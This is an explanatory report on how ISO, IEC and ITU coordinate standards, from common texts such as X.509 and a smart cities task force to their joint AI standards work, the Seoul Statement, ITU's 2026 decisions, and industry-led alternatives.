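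The twelve weeks allow time for coordination. An expert from ITU-T's study groups on security or smart cities who saw the proposal in early August still had time to object or suggest joint work. ITU-T has no vote in SC 27, so it would have to write to the subcommittee or persuade national members to raise the issue. The lists don't require anyone to check for overlaps, but the IEC list has a column for other committees that may be interested. For one IEC proposal, on software agents in industrial automation, that column lists a JTC 1 subcommittee.

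ISO and IEC would have had much less warning about ITU's work. The section headed "New work items at ITU" contains 48 texts, all of which ITU-T had already approved or agreed in July. Whoever produced the section had searched by approval date, apparently by mistake. ISO and IEC experts who relied on the July list would therefore have learned about these texts too late to influence them. Some had earlier contact through other channels. For example, ITU-T had a liaison with JTC 1's data centre subcommittee on its guidelines for measuring the environmental impact of data centres.

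### Common texts with JTC 1

ITU-T and JTC 1 can avoid duplication altogether by publishing the same standard with identical wording, which they call a common text. It has both an ITU number and an ISO/IEC number. One example is X.509, also known as ISO/IEC 9594-8, which defines the digital certificates that web browsers use to check a site's identity. If the two bodies had published different formats, software makers would have had to choose one or support both.

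To produce a common text, the two sides either draft separately and exchange versions or form a joint team. Each then approves the result under its own rules, so they have to coordinate their timetables. They also have to coordinate corrections after publication, because a correction made by only one side would make the texts differ. On the same day in July 2026, ITU-T approved a third set of corrections to X.509 and a new common text, X.506 (also numbered ISO/IEC 9594-13), on how to replace old cryptographic algorithms with new ones.

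The technical experts do this work under the guide that ITU-T and JTC 1 maintain. The practice is older than the WSC and does not depend on it. It is probably the most effective protection against duplicate standards described here, but it covers only information technology and requires both sides to want the same document. The boards also asked the SPCG to consider extending joint working groups, which ISO and IEC already had, to ITU-T. The SPCG's 2022 and 2025 reports mention no progress on this.

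### The joint smart cities task force

Smart cities are a harder case, because all three organizations had already begun work on them. The subject includes power grids, sensors, transport and city planning, so each had reason to be involved. They held World Smart City Forums from 2016 to 2018, where participants proposed a single definition of a smart city and a map of existing standards. In 2019 they set up a task force to reduce overlap and find new areas for cooperation. ITU's terms of reference for the task force set a two-year term, which the technical boards could extend, and required a short progress report to the boards every year. ITU lists three co-chairs, each of whom led one organization's main group on smart cities.

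The task force soon became part of the dispute about the SPCG. The SG20 chair objected to the SPCG acting as a "clearing house" for the task force, which was supposed to report directly to the boards, and said SG20 had never agreed to such oversight. The SPCG's leaders conceded that they had no legal basis for the role, but said the task force's leaders had wanted somewhere to take informal questions. The SG20 chair also complained that the task force was getting into the details of ITU-T's work, although it could hardly have found overlaps without doing so.

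In the March 2021 work programme, the WSC asked the SPCG to review the lessons learned from the task force. No account of that review or of the task force's results has been found, so it's unclear whether the three organizations ever agreed on a definition or completed the map. City standards still come from many groups. In July 2026, ISO's committee on sustainable cities and two groups within JTC 1 had new proposals on cities out for a vote. Somebody still has to check whether these conflict, though they may not, since one is about net zero indicators and another is about cybersecurity.

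## How AI became a shared priority

AI came up at WSC meetings several years before it became a joint priority. Chaesub Lee raised machine intelligence in 2017. In February 2018 the guest speaker, Alan Wolff of the WTO, gave the leaders a reason to take up the subject. In the full text of his speech, attached to the meeting report, he listed AI with robotics, 3D printing and virtual reality as areas where "we are working from a clean slate".

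Wolff contrasted this with cars. European and American regulations offer similar levels of safety, but regulators developed them in parallel, so complying with both is costly. Harmonizing them now would mean changing rules that manufacturers have already built their products around. In AI, nobody had much to give up yet. Wolff knew that other organizations, including several in the United States, also wrote standards, so he asked ISO, IEC and ITU to set an example by avoiding overlaps and being open about how they did it.

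The leaders took up his remarks on trade but not those on AI. The rolling plan they discussed later in the meeting covered seven areas, none of which was AI. The closest item on the agenda was the 2018 theme for World Standards Day, the "Fourth Industrial Revolution", a popular label for AI, robotics and related technologies. The plan reported in 2019 didn't include AI either.

### Separate programmes

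By 2018, ISO and IEC already had a subcommittee for AI, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, which they had created in 2017. Its subjects include terminology, data quality and risk management. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, was published in 2023 and tells organizations how to manage the AI systems they build or use, for example by assigning responsibilities and assessing risks. Auditors can certify an organization against the standard, but certification covers how the organization is run and doesn't show that a particular AI model is safe.

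According to Digital Watch, ISO's president, Sung Hwan Cho, told a 2025 panel that a third of SC 42's members come from developing countries. This figure presumably counts national bodies. It doesn't show how many experts those countries send or how much of the drafting they do.

ITU's programme is broader and includes much that isn't standards work. It runs AI for Good, a yearly summit in Geneva with an online programme, competitions and training. ITU counted more than 11,000 delegates from 170 countries at the 2025 summit, which it organized with 53 UN agencies. Most technical preparation happens in focus groups, temporary ITU-T groups that outsiders can join. They study a subject and pass their reports to a permanent study group, which may write a Recommendation. Nine focus groups finished between 2022 and 2024. Five had AI in their names, and these covered health, farming, driving, natural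 disasters and environmental efficiency.

Broadly, SC 42 writes general standards for AI, while ITU-T deals with AI in networks and specific applications. Either is free to work in the other's area.

### The joint turn in 2024

The three organizations made their first prominent joint promise on AI at the AI for Good summit of 30 and 31 May 2024. In a July report to TSAG, ITU (2024) describes it as a "commitment to providing a unified framework for AI standards development" but doesn't explain what the framework would contain. The phrase could have meant one agreed set of standards, a plan for dividing up the work or, most likely, just closer coordination, since the organizations kept their separate committees and approval rules.

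They also announced a more specific project at the summit, the AI and Multimedia Authenticity Standards Collaboration. It covers three ways to deal with fake images, video and sound. A watermark is a signal hidden in the content. A provenance record travels with a file and lists the file's origin and edits. Detection software looks for signs that a file is fake. Watermarks and provenance records depend on common formats, because a record that a camera attaches is of little use if a news site's software cannot read it.

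In its September report to ITU-T's assembly, ITU (2024) states that the WSC leads this collaboration, which makes it one of the few AI projects attributed to the partnership itself. Other participants include the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group that writes a specification for provenance records, and the Joint Photographic Experts Group, which develops the JPEG image formats under all three organizations. The July report also listed the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, but the September report does not. By July 2025 the collaboration had produced papers on standards and policy. These can help governments and companies choose among existing methods, but any new standard must still come from one of the participating bodies.

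The United Nations gave the joint work political backing in September 2024, when its members adopted the Global Digital Compact, which calls on standards bodies to collaborate on AI standards that work together across borders. The WSC had lobbied on the subject, arguing in a statement that the Compact's principles would have a lasting effect on technology only if international standards reflected them. The Compact isn't binding, and ISO and IEC aren't UN agencies, so they had no obligation to act on it.

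At ITU-T's assembly in New Delhi from 15 to 24 October, ITU's members adopted Resolution 101, which concerns ITU's own work on AI. The first International AI Standards Summit took place alongside the assembly. ITU's September report names the WSC as the summit's organizer, whereas ITU's *Outcome of the International AI Standards Summit 2025* (2026) credits ITU "in partnership with ISO and IEC". The difference may only be in wording, but it makes it hard to tell how much the WSC itself did.

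### The AI standards database

The AI Standards Exchange Database came together faster, in about nine months. Work started around the October 2024 assembly, and Bilel Jamoussi, deputy to the TSB Director, presented the database at AI for Good on 11 July 2025 as a response to the Compact and Resolution 101.

The database gives access to more than 700 AI standards and technical reports. Users can search by keyword or filter by industry. In Jamoussi's demonstration, a search for AI in health found three standards from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association that also writes standards. According to ITU's *AI standards exchange database welcomes contributions*, the first entries came from ISO, IEC, ITU, IEEE and the IETF, and other standards bodies can apply to join. A steering committee of the contributing organizations oversees the database.

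The figure of 700 includes both standards and technical reports, which set no requirements, and covers documents from five organizations. It may also include unfinished standards, which the database tracks. It therefore doesn't measure what the WSC's members have agreed together, but it does show how much had changed since Wolff's clean slate seven years earlier.

An expert who finds a similar project in the database before starting a new one can avoid duplicating it. However, no one is required to check the database, and a listing doesn't show which of two overlapping standards a government should use.

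### The Seoul summit and Statement

ISO, IEC and ITU jointly organized the second International AI Standards Summit, which the Korean Agency for Technology and Standards hosted in Seoul on 2 and 3 December 2025. The sessions covered AI governance and risk, interoperability and product testing, digital infrastructure, and help for emerging economies.

Published attendance figures differ. The joint press release from ISO, issued on the first morning, gave an expected attendance of more than 300 participants from 65 countries. ITU's *Key international organizations align on AI standards*, published the same day, gave the same numbers in the past tense. ITU's report to TSAG the following month gives about 270 participants from 49 countries. This later figure is more credible because it was reported after the event and ITU had no obvious reason to understate attendance.

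The three organizations issued the Seoul Statement at nine o'clock on the first morning. They must therefore have agreed the text beforehand, and the participants did not negotiate it at the summit. In it, IEC, ISO and ITU make four commitments:

1. To bring "socio-technical dimensions" into standards. This means considering how a system affects people, organizations and the environment where it is used, as well as how well it performs technically.
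2. To improve understanding of how standards and human rights affect each other, and to consider human rights throughout an AI system's life.
3. To strengthen a community of many kinds of participants that develops and applies AI standards.
4. To work with governments and companies on training, so that more countries can benefit from AI.

These commitments are aims more than obligations. The Statement sets no deadlines or budget, assigns nobody to carry them out, and gives outsiders no way to measure whether one has failed. Failure would be especially hard to show for the second commitment, which is to "deepen the understanding". ITU's report to TSAG says the Statement sets out "priority actions" for turning visions into concrete steps, which makes the text sound more specific than it is.

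The Statement also doesn't repeat the 2024 promise of a unified framework or address the questions Wolff had raised about overlaps between the three organizations and who should write which AI standards. It doesn't name the WSC, although ITU's news article does.

Some of the commitments built on work already under way at ITU. In 2024 its secretariat was discussing human rights with the study groups and working with the UN human rights office, and that September it announced an AI Skills Coalition for training. This earlier work makes the Statement more credible as a description of what ITU intends, but also makes it hard to identify anything that happened because of the commitments made in Seoul.

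### What followed in 2026

ITU circulated the Seoul Statement to TSAG in January 2026. AI for Good took place in July alongside a UN forum on digital development. ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026) reports more than 12,000 participants from 177 countries. That figure covers both events, so it isn't directly comparable with the previous year's. The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting open to every country, was held the same week. ITU's closing release mentions standards but not ISO, IEC or the WSC.

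AI for Good also announced a new focus group on agentic AI, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. The group will work on digital identities for AI agents and on keeping their behaviour accountable. This would be a good test of the three organizations' coordination, because an IEC proposal on software agents in industrial automation was circulating that same month. The SPCG reviews proposals for new focus groups, but it isn't clear whether it reviewed this one. It is also unclear whether the three organizations held a third AI standards summit in 2026.

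ITU, acting alone, made the partners' most important AI decisions of the year. Its plenipotentiary conference, where member states set the agency's direction for four years, met in Doha from 9 to 27 November. Gibson (2026) reports in *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* that the agreed priorities include promoting secure and interoperable AI and supporting international AI standards. Member states also want ITU to help developing countries build AI skills. These decisions direct ITU's work but do not bind ISO or IEC.

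Governments had disagreed about AI before the conference, which received six proposals to change Resolution 214, ITU's 2022 resolution on AI. CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU "Artificial Intelligence" Resolution*, an opinion piece by the consultant Anthony Rutkowski, describes five as modest. The sixth, from the United States, would have replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" and barred ITU from work supporting AI governance, regulation and ethics.

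Such a ban would have been hard to reconcile with the Seoul Statement, in which ITU promised to help strengthen a community developing standards for the "governance of AI". It is unclear what happened to the proposal. According to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*, 179 of ITU's 194 member states attended and 158 signed the final texts, but ITU restricts access to the provisional version. The published priorities on AI do not mention ethics or governance. They might have been left out as a compromise with the United States, or just because the summary is short.

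### How the leaders explain the joint effort

Seizo Onoe, the TSB Director, makes the most direct case for working through the WSC, arguing that no single organization can cover all the technology involved. In ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact*, he calls the partnership "key to comprehensive standards development for AI". He also sees a political purpose, arguing in a World Standards Day article, *Standards capture consensus on technologies for a better world*, that governments provide leadership while technical experts help clarify their vision and priorities.

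IEC's Philippe Metzger puts more weight on implementation. At the database launch he described the job of standards bodies as translating principles into practice, and said AI needed this translation to become "actual governance". He thought the bodies had to collaborate in a structured way for their standards to be clear and coherent. He also wanted people to judge the bodies by the real effects of their standards, which neither the size of the database nor attendance at a summit would show.

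ISO President Cho, rather than Secretary-General Sergio Mujica, made ISO's case at the database launch and in the Seoul announcement. He argued that AI standards should address society as well as technology, and that developing countries should take part. He presented the Seoul Statement as a commitment to closer cooperation.

Doreen Bogdan-Martin, ITU's Secretary-General, argues for international cooperation in general. After the July 2026 events she said that AI governance, innovation and digital development were "not separate challenges". At the opening in Doha she urged delegates to help countries deal with technologies advancing faster than institutions can adapt, according to Xinhua's *Int'l telecom body chief urges cooperation to bridge digital divide* (2026). She did not present the WSC as the answer in either statement.

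### Are consensus standards too slow for AI?

At the database launch, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN Secretary-General's envoy for digital and emerging technologies, told the panel that the usual cycle for developing standards was "not fit for purpose" for AI. He added that governments and companies were often confused by the number of standards, some of which might overlap.

ITU's own dates support him. These are the five AI focus groups that finished between 2022 and 2024:

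| Subject | Start | End | Duration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Health | July 2018 | September 2023 | 5 years 2 months |
| Environmental efficiency | May 2019 | December 2022 | 3 years 7 months |
| Driving | October 2019 | September 2022 | 2 years 11 months |
| Natural disasters | December 2020 | March 2024 | 3 years 3 months |
| Farming | October 2021 | June 2024 | 2 years 8 months |

The focus groups took about three and a half years on average, and their work was preparatory. A study group doesn't have to wait for a focus group to finish, but its drafts still need approval. JTC 1 isn't obviously faster, since its smart-city security proposal has a 36-month schedule. AI companies can release several generations of models in that time.

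Gill thought standards bodies could respond faster if they cooperated more closely and each used its own strengths. This is plausible where cooperation saves two committees from writing the same document. But cooperation also takes time, because both sides must approve a common text and more participants can mean more objections to settle. The database took only nine months partly because nobody had to reach consensus on the contents of a standard.

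Many AI standards don't need to be updated for each new model. Definitions, management procedures and formats for provenance records can remain useful as models change. This is less true of safety tests, because a test written for one generation of models may miss what the next can do. Onoe has said that AI is evolving very fast and that ITU wants its standards to keep pace, but he hasn't claimed that the problem is solved.

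### Alternatives led by industry

In November 2026 three standards bodies, ETSI in Europe, TTA in South Korea and TTC in Japan, signed a letter of intent to explore a new industry-led model for writing AI standards, according to Telecompaper's *ETSI to explore 3GPP-inspired AI standards partnership with Japanese, South Korean peers*. ETSI had already renewed its agreement with TTA in March 2025 (ETSI, 2025) and held a workshop with TTC a year later.

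Their example is 3GPP, the partnership that writes the specifications for mobile networks. Company engineers do most of the work in shared technical groups, and the participating standards bodies then publish the results as their own standards. This keeps several bodies from writing competing texts that they must later reconcile. It has worked for successive generations of mobile phones, in an industry where companies need each other's equipment to connect. AI developers have less need for this, since one company's model can be useful without connecting to a competitor's.

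Such a partnership wouldn't necessarily displace ISO, IEC and ITU. In mobile networks, ITU sets the requirements for each generation and 3GPP submits detailed technology to meet them. AI could follow a similar pattern. The letter of intent covers only preliminary activities, so it is too early to say whether its three signatories want to complement the WSC's members or compete with them.

CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* (2026) reported in September that the three companies were considering regulating themselves through a body for AI safety standards. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes a plan modelled on FINRA, which oversees brokerage firms in the United States and can fine or expel them. A body with similar powers could enforce its rules on its members, which ISO, IEC and ITU cannot do with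 voluntary standards. It could also draw directly on the companies' knowledge of their newest models.

Its weakness would be legitimacy, because a few competitors writing rules for themselves might choose ones that suit them, and other countries would have little say. The companies would also find it hard to meet the WTO committee's principles of openness, consensus and attention to developing countries, so a government that adopted their standards could not count on the trade-law protection that international standards offer. These problems matter less if the main purpose is to control how the three companies develop their most advanced models.
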